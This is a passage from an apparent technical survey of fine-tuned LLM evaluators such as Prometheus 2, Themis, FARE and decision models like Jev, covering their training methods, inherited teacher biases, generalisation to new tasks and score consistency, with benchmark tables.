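If a parameter is 0.30 in the pointwise model and 0.10 in the pairwise model, merging them with α = 0.5 gives 0.20. Averaging is possible because both models start from the same base, so a given parameter has much the same function in each. The released versions use a variant, DARE-Linear, which randomly discards some of each model's changes from the base and scales up the rest before averaging.

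Kim and colleagues compared this with the alternatives on two open models from the French company Mistral. The pointwise figures are average correlations with GPT-4's scores, and the pairwise figures are average agreement with human preferences:

| Training | Mistral 7B, pointwise | Mistral 7B, pairwise | Mixtral 8x7B, pointwise | Mixtral 8x7B, pairwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (prompting) | 0.417 | 64.1% | 0.541 | 74.6% |
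| Pointwise data only | 0.539 | 64.8% | 0.625 | 64.4% |
| Pairwise data only | – | 72.6% | – | 75.4% |
| Both datasets together | 0.485 | 73.1% | 0.595 | 75.3% |
| Two models merged | 0.624 | 73.5% | 0.670 | 79.2% |

Training on both datasets together made pointwise scoring worse than training on pointwise data alone. Merging made it better. (The paper gives two different FLASK results for the merged 7B model. The lower one would reduce its average from 0.624 to 0.610, which doesn't change the order.)

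Merging models can help because their random errors cancel out, so the researchers tested whether this explained the benefit. They merged two pointwise models trained from different random seeds, and the result, at 0.517, was slightly worse than a single model. The benefit must therefore come from combining the two formats. They guess that scoring and comparing are similar enough to share skills but different enough to interfere when a model learns them at the same time, though they say a proper explanation is still missing.

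Training clearly improves agreement with human scores, though by less than the table might suggest. On FLASK, the correlation with human graders was 0.377 for prompted Mistral 7B, 0.545 for the merged model and 0.679 for GPT-4.

Kim and colleagues admit that training also makes the evaluator less flexible. Prometheus 2 can only give a score from 1 to 5 or choose between two texts. A user who wants a ten-point scale or a checklist can get it from a commercial model by rewriting the prompt.

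### Widening the range of tasks and criteria

An evaluator trained on only a few criteria may not learn to apply new ones. Kim and colleagues trained a second version of Llama 2 Chat on FLASK's 12 broad rubrics instead of their own 1,000 specific ones. On new rubrics it reached 0.454, barely above the untrained model's 0.450. Later projects have tried other ways to add variety.

For *Themis*, Hu, Lin and colleagues (2024) gathered 58 existing datasets of human ratings, with about half a million rated texts across nine tasks, including summarisation, dialogue, stories and translation. Many of the datasets named a quality without defining it, so the researchers wrote the missing definitions. They then had GPT-4 rate the texts several times, explaining each rating, and filtered the results. They kept a text only if at least half of GPT-4's ratings agreed, gave priority to texts where the agreed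 rating was close to the human one, and had GPT-4 check whether each explanation fitted its rating and the quality being rated. This left about 67,000 examples.

The resulting model, built on Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, needs no reference answer. On six datasets that Hu and colleagues held out of training, its scores had an average Spearman correlation with human ratings of 0.542, compared with 0.521 for GPT-4. It did better than GPT-4 on summaries and stories, and worse on translation and dialogue. Most of these tests covered kinds of task that were in its training data, so they show that a small model can match a large one on the kinds of task it was trained on.

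Leng, Jin and colleagues (2025) thought that criteria for a whole type of task were too coarse, since one maths question may need a full proof while another needs only a number. To train their evaluator, *Praetor*, they had language models write separate criteria for each question, along with reference answers and critiques, producing about 947,000 training examples in English and Chinese. They left the criteria out of some examples so that the model had to write its own before judging. Users can give Praetor a rubric or leave it out.

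Praetor's base model was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which Leng and colleagues also tested with prompting alone. On AlignBench, a Chinese benchmark, training raised the correlation from 0.68 to 0.81 when they supplied criteria and from 0.62 to 0.68 when they did not. On FLASK, the correlation rose only from 0.66 to 0.69, below the 0.71 of GPT-4o mini, a cheap commercial model. These gains are much smaller than those of Prometheus, partly because Praetor's base model already scored text fairly well.

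A third approach is to map out the criteria in advance. In *UFEval*, Hong, Ying and colleagues (2025) arranged 112 criteria in a tree. One branch holds general criteria such as fluency, and the other holds task-specific ones, such as how engaging a story is. Their dataset, FRABench, has 60,400 pairs of responses involving text, images or both, each labeled on about 11 criteria. They argued that criteria overlap, so a model that has learned to judge creativity and naturalness can also judge engagement to some extent.

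To test this, they left 27 qualities and 10 kinds of task out of training. On text, their 7-billion-parameter model agreed with human annotators 78.3% of the time on the qualities left out. When prompted instead of fine-tuned, the same base model agreed 49.1% of the time and its 72-billion-parameter version 77.3%, so training made up for a tenfold difference in size.

### Three ways to train on the same pair

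A human annotator compares two answers to the instruction "Explain to a ten-year-old why the sky is blue", judging them by whether a child could follow them. Response A explains that air bounces blue light around more than red light, so blue reaches us from all over the sky. Response B explains that scattering varies with the inverse fourth power of the wavelength. The annotator prefers A.

Supervised fine-tuning needs a complete evaluation for the model to imitate, such as "B is correct, but a child would not know what an inverse fourth power is. A is better." Training raises the probability the model gives to each token of this text, given the tokens before it. The loss for a token with probability p is −ln p, so the loss on the verdict "A" falls from 0.69 to 0.11 as its probability rises from 0.5 to 0.9. But the verdict is one token among many, and most of the training signal comes from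 the wording of the explanation. Prometheus, Praetor and UFEval all use this method, which is why training them required so much written feedback.

Preference optimisation needs a good and a bad evaluation of the same material. The bad one here might be "B is more precise, so B is better." The most common version, direct preference optimisation (DPO), compares the model with a frozen copy made before this stage of training:

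loss = −ln σ(β × [ln(p(good) / p₀(good)) − ln(p(bad) / p₀(bad))])

Here p is the probability the model assigns to the whole evaluation, and p₀ is the probability the frozen copy assigns to it. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how close the model stays to the copy. At the start p equals p₀, so the bracket is 0, σ gives 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the good evaluation and halves that of the bad one, the bracket becomes ln 4. With β = 1, σ then gives 0.8 and the loss falls to 0.22.

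Themis went through this stage after supervised fine-tuning. Hu and colleagues reused GPT-4's repeated ratings to form the pairs. An evaluation with the most common rating counted as good, and one with a different rating counted as bad. They also subtracted an amount from the value inside σ that grows with the gap between the two ratings. If the most common rating is 4, training has to lower the probability of an evaluation that gives a 1 more than that of one that gives a 3.

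Reinforcement learning on verdicts needs only the annotator's answer, such as "A". The model writes several evaluations of its own, and a program gives each a reward of 1 if it picks A and 0 if it picks B. If the model writes four evaluations and three pick A, the average reward is 0.75, so the three correct evaluations are 0.25 above average and the wrong one is 0.75 below. GRPO, a popular algorithm, divides these differences by the standard deviation of the rewards, then makes the correct evaluations more likely and the wrong one less likely.

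If all four evaluations pick the same response, none gets an above-average reward and the model learns nothing from the pair, so the examples must be neither too easy nor too hard. The reward also ignores the reasoning. An evaluation that picks A because A comes first gets the same reward as one based on reasoning about the child. Showing the pair in both orders helps with that shortcut, but not with others, such as a preference for the shorter answer.

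### Evaluators trained by reinforcement learning

Training an evaluator appeals to developers because collecting people's preferences costs far less than collecting written critiques. For some questions, a program can check which answer is right, so people don't have to supply either.

In *J1*, a project at Meta, Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025) turned questions with and without checkable answers into judging tasks with a known correct verdict. The model learned to outline criteria, write its own reference answer and recheck the responses, whereas Prometheus's users have to provide the criteria and usually the reference answer. The versions with 8 and 70 billion parameters each beat all earlier judges of their size, including some that had learned from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. On some benchmarks J1 beat R1 itself, a much larger model.

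*Think-J* (2025) offers a more controlled comparison of training methods. It also uses the correctness of the verdict as feedback, and it needed only 9,832 training samples. With the same base model and data, it beat the other ways of fine-tuning a judge, including rejection sampling, where the model writes many evaluations and then imitates only the correct ones. Since rejection sampling also selects for correct verdicts, its weaker results suggest that a judge benefits from having its mistakes marked as wrong during training.

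Some of the improvement may come from reasoning rather than training, because these judges reason at length before they answer, and reasoning helps untrained models too. Subramanian (2026), in *To Jev or Not to Jev*, tested Qwen3.5-4B, a small general model, on JudgeBench, where the judge has to pick the correct one of two responses. The model was right 65.6% of the time when it gave only a verdict and 84.0% when it could first write up to about 4,000 tokens of reasoning. The fair baseline for a judge trained by reinforcement learning is therefore the same base model with the same room to reason. If the base model has to answer immediately, a gain of 18 points could come from reasoning alone.

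*RUBRIC-ARROW* (2026) extends the method to rubrics. It trains a pointwise judge from human preferences, which show which of two texts people preferred but not what score either deserves. The judge scores each text separately, and training rewards it when the preferred text gets the higher score. The method also trains a model that writes the rubric, alternating between the two models and keeping one fixed while it trains the other. Unlike earlier methods of this kind, it does not need a leading commercial model to supply labels during reinforcement learning.

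*Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to train the rubric writer while keeping the judge fixed. If the rubric leads the judge to give the sky explanation for children a 4 and the technical one a 2, the writer gets a reward of 1. A tie or a reversed order earns 0. This is close to the automatic prompt search that advocates of criteria prompts use, but it produces a model that can write a rubric for any new task. The paper warns that telling two given responses apart is a different goal from describing what the task requires. If people happened to prefer longer responses in the training data, a rubric that rewarded length would often earn the reward.

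### Decision models

A decision model is an evaluator trained as a classifier. It receives a text, a question and a fixed list of answers, and returns a probability for each answer without generating text. The company TypeSafe made the format popular with Jev, which it released in early access in September 2026. Jev supports yes-or-no questions, choices between named options, and scores on a scale.

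Geuter, Cheng and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Releasing the Inner Jev*, explain how to build one from an ordinary language model. In the sky example, the prompt would contain the instruction and both responses, then ask which response is easier for a child to follow and list the options as A and B. The model reads the prompt once and produces a number, called a logit, for every token that could come next. The decision model ignores all of them except those for A and B, and converts these into probabilities. For K options with logits z₁ to z_K, the probability of option k is

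p(k) = exp(z_k / T) / [exp(z₁ / T) + … + exp(z_K / T)]

With logits of 2.0 for A and 0.5 for B, and the temperature T set to 1, the probabilities are 0.82 for A and 0.18 for B. G-Eval's weighted score uses the same information, but a decision model computes nothing beyond these probabilities, so a judgment takes a single pass through the model.

T is a "temperature" that corrects overconfidence. At T = 2, the same logits give 0.68 and 0.32, so A is still the answer, but with less confidence. Developers choose T using questions with known answers, so that answers given 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time. According to AI Engineer's *Jev CEO* (2026), TypeSafe pursues the same goal with a method it calls Reinforcement Learning for Calibrated Decisions.

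None of this requires training a model for evaluation, and Geuter and colleagues first tried it without such training. They rated models from 0 to 100 on a mixture of accuracy and calibration. Google's open-weight Gemma 4, with 31 billion parameters, scored 79.6 before this training, and Jev scored 80.1. Training on 261,561 questions raised Gemma's score to 89.0.

Most developers train decision models with LoRA, which freezes the original parameters and adds small matrices that adjust the model's calculations. *Zuse* (2026), a decision model for European languages, combines LoRA with a "head", a small final layer that turns the model's internal state into scores for the options. Training only the head isn't enough, because it can't change how the model processes the question. In *Large Decision Models* (2026), training only the head improved accuracy on new tasks by 0.1 points, while LoRA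 improved it by 5.6.

A trained decision model can still have the drawbacks that Kim and colleagues saw in GPT-4. TypeSafe, for example, has published neither Jev's weights nor its training recipe. Other decision models are more open, such as Perplexity's Decider, an open-weight fine-tune of the general model Qwen3.8-27B. Decider is one of the two decision models that Rao and Callison-Burch tested against ordinary LLM judges.

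Evaluators are less accurate on hard questions when they don't write out their reasoning. Subramanian tested Kev-4B, an open decision model. Even with a checklist of questions for each response, it reached 68.3% on JudgeBench, close to Qwen3.5-4B without reasoning and 15.7 points behind Qwen with it. The two models are the same size, so size can't explain that gap. Judging tone may not require reasoning, but a judge that has to find the error in a calculation does better if it can do the calculation.

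### Errors inherited from the teacher

Few developers can pay people to write 100,000 critiques, so most get them from a strong language model, often a commercial one. An evaluator trained on these critiques can reproduce that model's mistakes. If GPT-4 overrates confident answers, a model trained on its ratings will learn to overrate them too.

Prometheus, which was trained on data from GPT-4, can predict GPT-4's intended scores better than GPT-4 itself. On Feedback Bench, the "correct" score is the one GPT-4 was aiming for when it wrote the response. When GPT-4 later graded these responses in the normal way, its scores had a correlation of 0.743 with the intended ones, compared with 0.860 for Prometheus. Kim and colleagues say this is natural for a model trained on such data. One possible explanation is that Prometheus learned to recognise how GPT-4 writes a deliberately mediocre answer,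 a skill that would be of little use on answers that are mediocre by accident.

UFEval allows a more direct check, because Hong and colleagues compared its judgments with those of both human annotators and GPT-4o, which supplied most of its training labels. On text tasks that were new to UFEval, it agreed with GPT-4o 81.7% of the time, while Anthropic's Claude 3.5, which had no such training, agreed 74.6% of the time. But Claude agreed with the human annotators more often than UFEval did, 83.0% of the time compared with 79.0%. A team that had tested only against GPT-4o would therefore have chosen the evaluator that agreed less often with people. This reversal didn't occur on image understanding, where UFEval's lead over Claude was about the same by either standard.

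Filtering the labels helps only with some errors. Leng and colleagues had two models grade each of Praetor's examples and discarded those where the scores disagreed. This removes errors that only one model makes, but not any bias that both share. Human reviewers rated samples of the data 2.75 out of 3 on average, though they looked at only 100 items of each type. Themis should benefit from its human ratings, but Hu and colleagues favoured texts where GPT-4 and people gave similar ratings, which removed many of the cases that could have taught the model where GPT-4 goes wrong.

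Decision models have the same problem, even when the teacher is open. *FunDM* (2026) trains a small head to reproduce an existing language model's answer probabilities without using any correct answers, so the training can't correct the model's errors. Geuter and colleagues used Qwen3.8-27B as a teacher for all but 11% of their training questions, usually averaging its answer with an existing label. The same model was on the panel of three that confirmed the answers to about three quarters of their test questions, so some of the rise from 79.6 to 89.0 may reflect closer agreement with Qwen. On public datasets, which other people had labelled, their trained models performed about as well as Jev.

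## Does a trained evaluator work on texts and criteria it was not trained on?

Developers usually test a trained evaluator on material they made the same way as its training data. Prometheus got its best results on such an in-domain test, but those results are weak evidence of how it would grade a hospital's letters to patients. Out-of-domain material can differ from the training data in the questions, the models that wrote the answers, the criterion or the verdict format. An evaluator may still score text accurately after one of these changes but not after another.

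### Four judges on one another's tests

The main early comparison is *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation*, which Huang, Qu and colleagues first posted in 2024 and last revised in May 2025. They ran four trained judges from 2023 on their own test sets and on each other's. JudgeLM and PandaLM (7 billion parameters each) were trained for pairwise comparison, Prometheus (13 billion) for pointwise scoring, and Auto-J (13 billion) for both.

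| Judge | JudgeLM test (accuracy) | PandaLM test (accuracy) | Auto-J test (agreement) | Prometheus test (correlation) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeLM | 82.4% | 68.2% | 45.3% | 0.398 |
| PandaLM | 66.4% | 69.0% | 40.0% | 0.417 |
| Auto-J | 77.8% | 72.2% | 53.6% | 0.614 |
| Prometheus | 54.2% | 45.3% | 47.8% | 0.864 |
| GPT-3.5, prompted | 72.6% | 64.4% | 42.7% | 0.636 |
| GPT-4, prompted | 84.2% | 75.8% | 56.9% | 0.742 |
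| *Source of labels* | GPT-4 | Humans | Humans | GPT-4 |

Prometheus easily beat GPT-4 on Prometheus's own test, but trailed it by 30 points on JudgeLM's. Its better result on JudgeLM's test, 54.2%, came from scoring each answer separately and comparing the scores. When Huang and colleagues asked it to compare the two answers directly, it got 24.6%.

The judges' performance fell mostly because the format changed. Judges trained on pairwise comparison did fairly well on another team's pairs. Auto-J did better than PandaLM on PandaLM's own test, and both JudgeLM and Auto-J did better than GPT-3.5 on all three pairwise tests. The judges also did badly on MT-Bench, where they scored between 48.7% and 55.2%, compared with 66.9% for GPT-4. MT-Bench conversations have several turns, while the judges' training examples had only one.

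The source of the labels affects how much weight these gaps deserve. GPT-4 labelled JudgeLM's test, so GPT-4's 84.2% there partly measures agreement with itself. JudgeLM's score there also benefits from its training on GPT-4's verdicts. On Prometheus's test, the labels are GPT-4's intended scores, which Prometheus was trained to predict. The two tests with human labels are fairer. GPT-4 led on both, but Auto-J, which has 13 billion parameters, was only 3.6 points behind on PandaLM's test and 3.3 behind on its own test.

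### Polished wrong answers

The trained judges did much worse on LLMBar, a benchmark that includes four adversarial sets. Each pair in these sets contains a correct answer and an incorrect one that looks better. For example, the incorrect answer might be three elegant paragraphs when the instruction asks for a one-sentence summary.

The trained judges picked the correct answer in 16.5% to 46.8% of pairs, depending on the judge and the set, while GPT-4 did so in 64.2% to 76.6%. Guessing would give about 50%, so a judge that scores 20% is strongly biased toward the wrong kind of answer. On LLMBar's ordinary pairs, the trained judges scored 53% to 70% and GPT-4 scored 93.5%.

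Huang and colleagues conclude that the judges' good in-domain results may rest on superficial features of the text. That seems right, but it doesn't show that the judges learned to rely on those features in training. The comparison is between the small trained models and GPT-4, and leaves out the small models they were trained from. Llama 2 might have wrongly preferred the same polished answers before it was trained to judge.

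### Judges that ignore the criterion

A user who wants to grade one specific quality needs an evaluator that grades the quality named in the prompt. Huang and colleagues tested this on invented facts (HaluEval), toxic language (ToxicChat) and unsafe replies (SALAD-Bench). They ran Auto-J on all three datasets and the 7-billion-parameter Prometheus on the first two. For each judge, they compared a prompt that named the quality with the judge's original general prompt.

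Naming the quality to be judged in the prompt made little difference. In spotting invented facts in answers to questions, Auto-J got 58.3% with the specific prompt and 59.6% with the general one. Prometheus got 47.9% and 48.9%, and GPT-4 got 72.5%. On toxicity, naming the quality lowered Prometheus's accuracy from 81.2% to 77.1%. Huang and colleagues had searched for the best cut-off score for each trained judge on these tasks, so a badly placed threshold does not explain these results.

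One possible exception is Auto-J's accuracy on SALAD-Bench, which appears to rise from 71.8% to 86.9% when the prompt names safety. However, the paper elsewhere gives 72.8% for what seems to be the same test, so the jump may be an error.

Prometheus is the most surprising failure here because its developers designed it to follow new rubrics. It had learned to apply unfamiliar rubrics to the kind of answers GPT-4 wrote for its training set, but that did not carry over to finding invented facts in text from other sources.

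### The classifier argument

Huang and colleagues argue that all these failures happen because fine-tuning turns a language model into a "task-specific classifier", a program that sorts one kind of input into a few categories and has lost the general ability to follow instructions.

To support this, they trained three new evaluators on each of the four datasets. The first was Vicuna, an open chatbot with 7 billion parameters, trained to write its verdict as text. The second was Vicuna with a new final layer that outputs a class or a score instead of text. The third was DeBERTa, an older type of language model, about a twentieth of Vicuna's size, that reads text but doesn't generate it.

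| Evaluator | JudgeLM test | PandaLM test | Auto-J test | Prometheus test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna, writing its verdict | 82.4% | 72.4% | 47.6% | 0.826 |
| Vicuna, as a classifier | 82.2% | 70.9% | 46.8% | 0.846 |
| DeBERTa, as a classifier | 81.3% | 72.3% | 31.7% | 0.835 |

DeBERTa matched the much larger chatbot on three of the four tests. It fell short on the Auto-J test, probably because many of the texts were longer than the 512 tokens DeBERTa can read. The three evaluators also gave similar verdicts. On Prometheus's test, their scores correlated with one another at 0.95 or higher, but with GPT-4's at only about 0.63.

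The experiment is good evidence that a model can pass these in-domain tests without much general ability. A developer who reports only such a test therefore hasn't shown that the evaluator can apply criteria in general. The experiment is weaker evidence that training destroyed an ability, because two models can get the same score whether or not one of them is capable of more.

An attempt to improve the judges by prompting gives better evidence that fine-tuning can reduce a model's ability to follow instructions. Huang and colleagues asked JudgeLM and PandaLM to explain their reasoning before giving a verdict. Both kept to the output format from their training and wrote no reasoning first, even though JudgeLM was built on Vicuna, a chatbot that people use because it follows instructions. Adding worked examples to the prompt cut JudgeLM's accuracy on its own test from 82.4% to 68.6%.

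Prompting techniques didn't always help the general models either. Asking GPT-3.5 to reason before answering raised its accuracy on PandaLM's test from 64.4% to 70.0%, but adding worked examples to the prompt lowered GPT-4's from 75.8% to 64.9%.

### Are these just the faults of 2023 models?

The four judges were small, built on weak early models, and trained on narrow data, in most cases with a single verdict format. Better base models and broader training might remove the problem.

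Small size no longer explains much of a model's poor performance as a judge. *SLMJury* (2026) tested 16 small open models as judges on eight benchmarks. Microsoft's Phi-4, with 14 billion parameters and no training for judging, agreed with the reference labels 89.6% of the time. Qwen3 with 4 billion parameters reached 87.8%. Better base models help both prompting and fine-tuning, so a new trained judge now has to beat a small general model that is far better than Llama 2.

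Several trained judges did not work well on code. *CodeJudgeBench* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested 26 models on picking the correct one of two programs, bug fixes or unit tests. The correct choice was determined by running the code or checking the known output, so the labels favoured no particular model. The trained judges Prometheus (14 billion parameters), Self-Taught (70 billion) and Skywork Critic (70 billion) averaged 57.0%, 56.4% and 56.0% accuracy across the three tasks. Qwen3, with 8 billion parameters and no training for judging, averaged 65.6%.

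Much of that gap comes from Qwen3 being a "thinking" model, which generates long reasoning before it answers. The three trained judges don't do this, and general models without long reasoning scored close to them, with 54.8% for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 59.1% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

The same benchmark includes a comparison that avoids this problem. Four of the models came from the same family of thinking models, DeepSeek's R1-Distill-Qwen, through different kinds of further training:

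| Model | Further training | 14 billion parameters | 32 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen | None | 64.7% | 67.7% |
| RM-R1 | Judging | 63.1% | 62.6% |
| DeepCoder | Writing code | 66.0% | – |
| AceReason-Nemotron | Solving maths and coding problems | 73.9% | – |

Training the model to judge made it slightly worse at judging code, and clearly worse at the larger size, while training it to solve problems made it 9 points better. Jiang and colleagues suspect that RM-R1's training data contained too little code and too much about general human preferences. However, they ran each trained judge with its developers' own prompt but prompted the general models to write a reference answer first, which may account for some of the difference.

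### Predicting which code developers prefer

Developers want more from code than correctness. Mittal, Shar and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation*, collected about 500 real choices by developers between two suggestions for each of three settings: automatic code completion, edits to existing code, and chat. They then tested how well thirteen judges predicted these choices, presenting each pair in both orders.

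The first figure in each cell below is accuracy over all pairs. Verdicts that changed with the order of the suggestions count as errors, so this figure can fall far below 50%. The second figure is accuracy over only the pairs where the judge chose the same suggestion in both orders.

| Judge | Completion | Edits | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Trained to judge* | | | |
| Prometheus 2 (7 billion) | 29.6 / 53.6 | 26.0 / 52.2 | 25.4 / 58.8 |
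| Selene 1 Mini (8 billion) | 37.7 / 59.0 | 31.6 / 51.8 | 19.0 / 63.8 |
| Selene 1 (70 billion) | 46.0 / 62.0 | 30.4 / 54.4 | 24.4 / 67.4 |
| Skywork Critic (70 billion) | 48.6 / 63.3 | 32.0 / 56.1 | 51.6 / 61.9 |
| *Prompted* | | | |
| Llama 3.1 (70 billion) | 46.4 / 62.0 | 31.8 / 51.8 | 27.8 / 66.8 |
| GPT-5 mini | 51.4 / 62.2 | 41.6 / 53.8 | 57.6 / 65.6 |
| GPT-5 | 54.2 / 62.7 | 40.8 / 53.4 | 51.6 / 62.3 |
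| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.6 / 68.1 | 38.8 / 54.0 | 52.4 / 64.5 |

Over all pairs, the prompted commercial models in the table did best in every setting. Among stable verdicts, the differences nearly disappear, and trained judges have the highest figures for edits and chat. But the stable-verdict figures exclude different pairs for each judge. Selene 1's 67.4% for chat covers only about a third of the pairs, while GPT-5 mini's 65.6% covers almost nine tenths. For a team that needs a verdict on every text, the figure over all pairs is the relevant one.

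Comparing Skywork Critic with Llama 3.1, the model it was built from, gives a rough check on the effect of training. The trained model scored 2 points higher on completions, almost the same on edits, and 24 points higher on chat. The whole chat gain came from more stable verdicts, since the trained model was 5 points less accurate on pairs where verdicts were stable.

The trained judges were also less accurate on long inputs. On code completions, Selene 1 was right for 47.3% of the prompts that fit its 4,096-token window and 18.2% of those that Mittal and colleagues had to truncate. Even on prompts that fit, the trained judges were mostly less accurate than the best model in each setting.

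None of the judges, trained or not, did well. The best in each setting beat chance by only 6 to 18 points. The task is also hard for people. On a sample of 30 edits, the majority view of human annotators matched the developer's choice 66.7% of the time. Good results on standard tests for judges were a poor predictor of results on this task. Skywork Critic scored 93.3% on RewardBench, a popular benchmark, but 32.0% on the edits.

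### What happens when better models write the answers

The texts an evaluator scores can change even when the user's task doesn't. For example, a company may train an evaluator on answers from its current chatbot and then replace the chatbot. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025) simulated this in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, using difficult maths problems from the DeepScaleR dataset.

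The models that wrote the answers fell into two groups. The weak group, mostly older models such as Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters and Qwen2 with 7 billion, solved 17% to 26% of the problems on a single attempt. The strong group, including Gemma 3 with 12 billion and Llama 3.3 with 70 billion, solved 42% to 50%. No model scored between 26% and 42%, so the division doesn't depend on an arbitrary cut-off.

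The researchers then trained nine judges for each group of answers, using three base models and three training methods (supervised fine-tuning, DPO, and the two combined). Each training pair had one correct and one incorrect answer from the same model, so that the judge couldn't rely on differences in style between models. A verdict counted as correct only if the judge picked the right answer with the pair shown in both orders, so random guessing would score 25%.

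Their main measure is the change in accuracy when a judge trained on weak answers has to grade strong ones:

FutureProof = accuracy on strong answers − accuracy on weak answers

The biggest loss was for a judge built on Mistral's model with 24 billion parameters, using both training methods:

| Version of the Mistral judge | Weak answers | Strong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Not trained to judge | 40.8% | 38.0% |
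| Trained on weak answers | 71.4% | 65.2% |
| Trained on strong answers | 68.5% | 71.1% |

Its FutureProof value is 65.2 − 71.4 = −6.2 points. All nine judges had negative values, ranging from −0.9 to −6.2 points and averaging −3.6.

Singh and colleagues interpret this as a failure to generalise, but their raw scores support a weaker conclusion. The three base models, which had not been trained to judge, also did an average of 3.5 points worse on the strong answers. A strong model's wrong answers are probably harder to catch. The FutureProof measure combines this difficulty with the effect of outdated training data.

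Judges trained on strong answers graded strong answers better than judges trained on weak answers did, by 0.3 to 7.6 points and by 4.1 on average. Eight of the nine judges trained on strong answers also graded strong answers better than weak ones, whereas the base models showed the reverse pattern. Training on answers like those the judge will grade therefore helps. Judges trained with supervised fine-tuning alone gained the least from fresh data, at most 2 points.

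Training on weak answers still made the Mistral judge 27 points more accurate on strong answers than its base model, and retraining added another 6 points. The retrained judges also remained usable on weak answers, where their accuracy ranged from 3.3 points below to 2.1 points above that of the judges trained on weak answers.

Training the old judge a little longer on new answers is cheaper than retraining from scratch. In Singh and colleagues' raw scores on new questions, the extra training recovered about half of the advantage of retraining for the Llama judge, less than a fifth for the Mistral judge with 24 billion parameters, and none for the one with 8 billion. These scores don't support their claim that the extra training removes most of that advantage.

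New questions caused a larger drop than new answers. The researchers compared each judge's accuracy on new answers to questions from its training data with its accuracy on other questions from the same dataset. Accuracy was lower on the other questions in 17 of 18 comparisons, by 4.9 points on average and by up to 10.2. The base models showed almost no difference, so training clearly caused the gap, probably because the judges had learned the solutions to some of the training problems. A developer who reuses training questions in the test set will therefore overstate the judge's accuracy, even if all the answers are new.

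Losses were smaller on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions on subjects from law to psychology, where the judges trained on weak answers lost between 0.1 and 1.8 points on strong ones. How fast a judge goes out of date therefore depends on the subject.

### Broader training, and where it helps

FARE, a pair of evaluators from Salesforce, best supports the defenders' reply. Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025, *Foundational Automatic Evaluators*) trained them on 2.5 million examples covering maths, code, chat, safety and the use of software tools. The examples came in five formats, including pairwise comparison, pointwise scoring and finding the first error in a chain of steps. This addresses two of the complaints about the 2023 judges, narrow data and a single format.

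The larger version, with 20 billion parameters, did better than its base model in all five pairwise comparison tests. It also beat trained judges with 70 billion parameters on every test where both had results.

| Benchmark | gpt-oss-20B (the base model), prompted | FARE-20B | GPT-5, prompted |
|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeBench | 59.4 | 64.3 | 84.9 |
| ReasoningJudgeBench | 50.5 | 57.1 | 79.6 |
| PPE Correctness | 71.7 | 74.4 | 87.0 |
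| RM-Bench | 89.9 | 90.5 | 93.8 |
| When2Call | 61.3 | 76.7 | 75.8 |

On four of the five, the gain was between 0.6 and 6.5 points, and GPT-5 stayed ahead. On the fifth, When2Call, FARE gained 15 points and passed GPT-5. When2Call tests whether an assistant correctly chooses to use a tool, answer directly, ask a question or refuse. FARE's training data included preference pairs from the When2Call project. Xu and colleagues filtered out training examples whose wording overlapped with the tests, so the test questions themselves were probably not in the training data, but FARE was still trained on the same kind of question, with the same kinds of right and wrong answer.

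FARE-20B's other large gain was on ProcessBench, where the judge has to find the faulty step in a mathematical solution. It scored 84.4, compared with 73.9 for its base model and 84.6 for GPT-5. The explanation is similar, since all of FARE's training examples for that format were about maths.

The smaller version, with 8 billion parameters, shows the same pattern against Qwen3-8B, the general chat model made from the same base. The evaluator was 15.6 points ahead on When2Call and 7.5 ahead on ReasoningJudgeBench, but about a point behind on both PPE Correctness and RM-Bench.

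FARE's training did transfer to some new material. On the unit tests from CodeJudgeBench, where RM-R1 had fallen behind its base model, FARE-20B beat its own base model by 11.7 points. Its training mixture had no code dataset specifically about judging unit tests, but it did include several other code datasets. Further training on only 15,000 pairs of programs added 10.5 points. A broadly trained evaluator can therefore be a good starting point for a team with some labelled data of its own.

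### Overlap with the texts to be judged

Narrow training can make an evaluator worse than its base model on other tasks. *Deploying Tiny LVLM Judges for Real-World Evaluation of Chart Models* (2025) describes a 2-billion-parameter judge trained to grade answers about charts. Training improved it on charts, but it did significantly worse than its base model on descriptions of molecules. GPT-4o produced the labels, so these results measure agreement with GPT-4o and not directly with people. Both tasks involve grading a text about an image, so a buyer might assume that a judge trained on one would work on the other.

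The training method may affect how well an evaluator's skill transfers to new tasks. *Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning for Enhanced Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) compared two image judges on a benchmark that neither had trained on. The judge trained by supervised fine-tuning did poorly with the unfamiliar pairwise format, while the one trained by reinforcement learning did much better. However, RM-R1 was also trained by reinforcement learning and did worse on code.

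Models trained to write criteria may transfer more easily than models trained to score. *GenRubric* (2026) trained three models to write rubrics, then tested them on professional fields absent from their training data. For all three, the trained model's rubrics produced rankings of answers closer to those from the experts' rubrics than the base model's rubrics did. Another model still has to score the answers.

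The accuracy of prompted general models also varies by subject. In *SLMJury*, the gap in accuracy between maths and general questions ranged from under 10 points in some model families to nearly 40 in others. A general model still needs testing, even though it was trained on far more kinds of text than a set of graded examples can contain.

Whether a trained evaluator is the better choice therefore depends mostly on how closely its training data matches the new task in subject, criterion, verdict format and the model that wrote the texts. FARE's developers published a list of their datasets, so a team can check whether it includes material like its own. TypeSafe has published no training recipe for Jev, so its customers can't check this.

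The more reliable check is for the team to label a few hundred of its own texts and score them with both the trained evaluator and its base model, using the same rubric and the same allowance for reasoning. With 300 texts and an accuracy of about 70%, the standard error is roughly 2.6 points, so a lead of 2 or 3 points could easily be chance. A lead as large as FARE's on When2Call would be obvious. The team should repeat the check with new questions when it replaces the model that writes the texts.

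## Does the evaluator give the same score twice?

A team that tests an evaluator on 300 of its own texts usually runs the test once. If a second run would change one verdict in ten, part of the measured accuracy is luck. Verdicts can also change when someone swaps the two texts, rewords the prompt or picks a different rating scale. That makes four kinds of consistency to test:

| What changes | What should stay the same | Typical measure |
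|---|---|---|
| Nothing (a repeated run) | The verdict or score | Flip rate; Krippendorff's alpha |
| The order of the two texts | The preferred text | Share of pairs where the preference changes |
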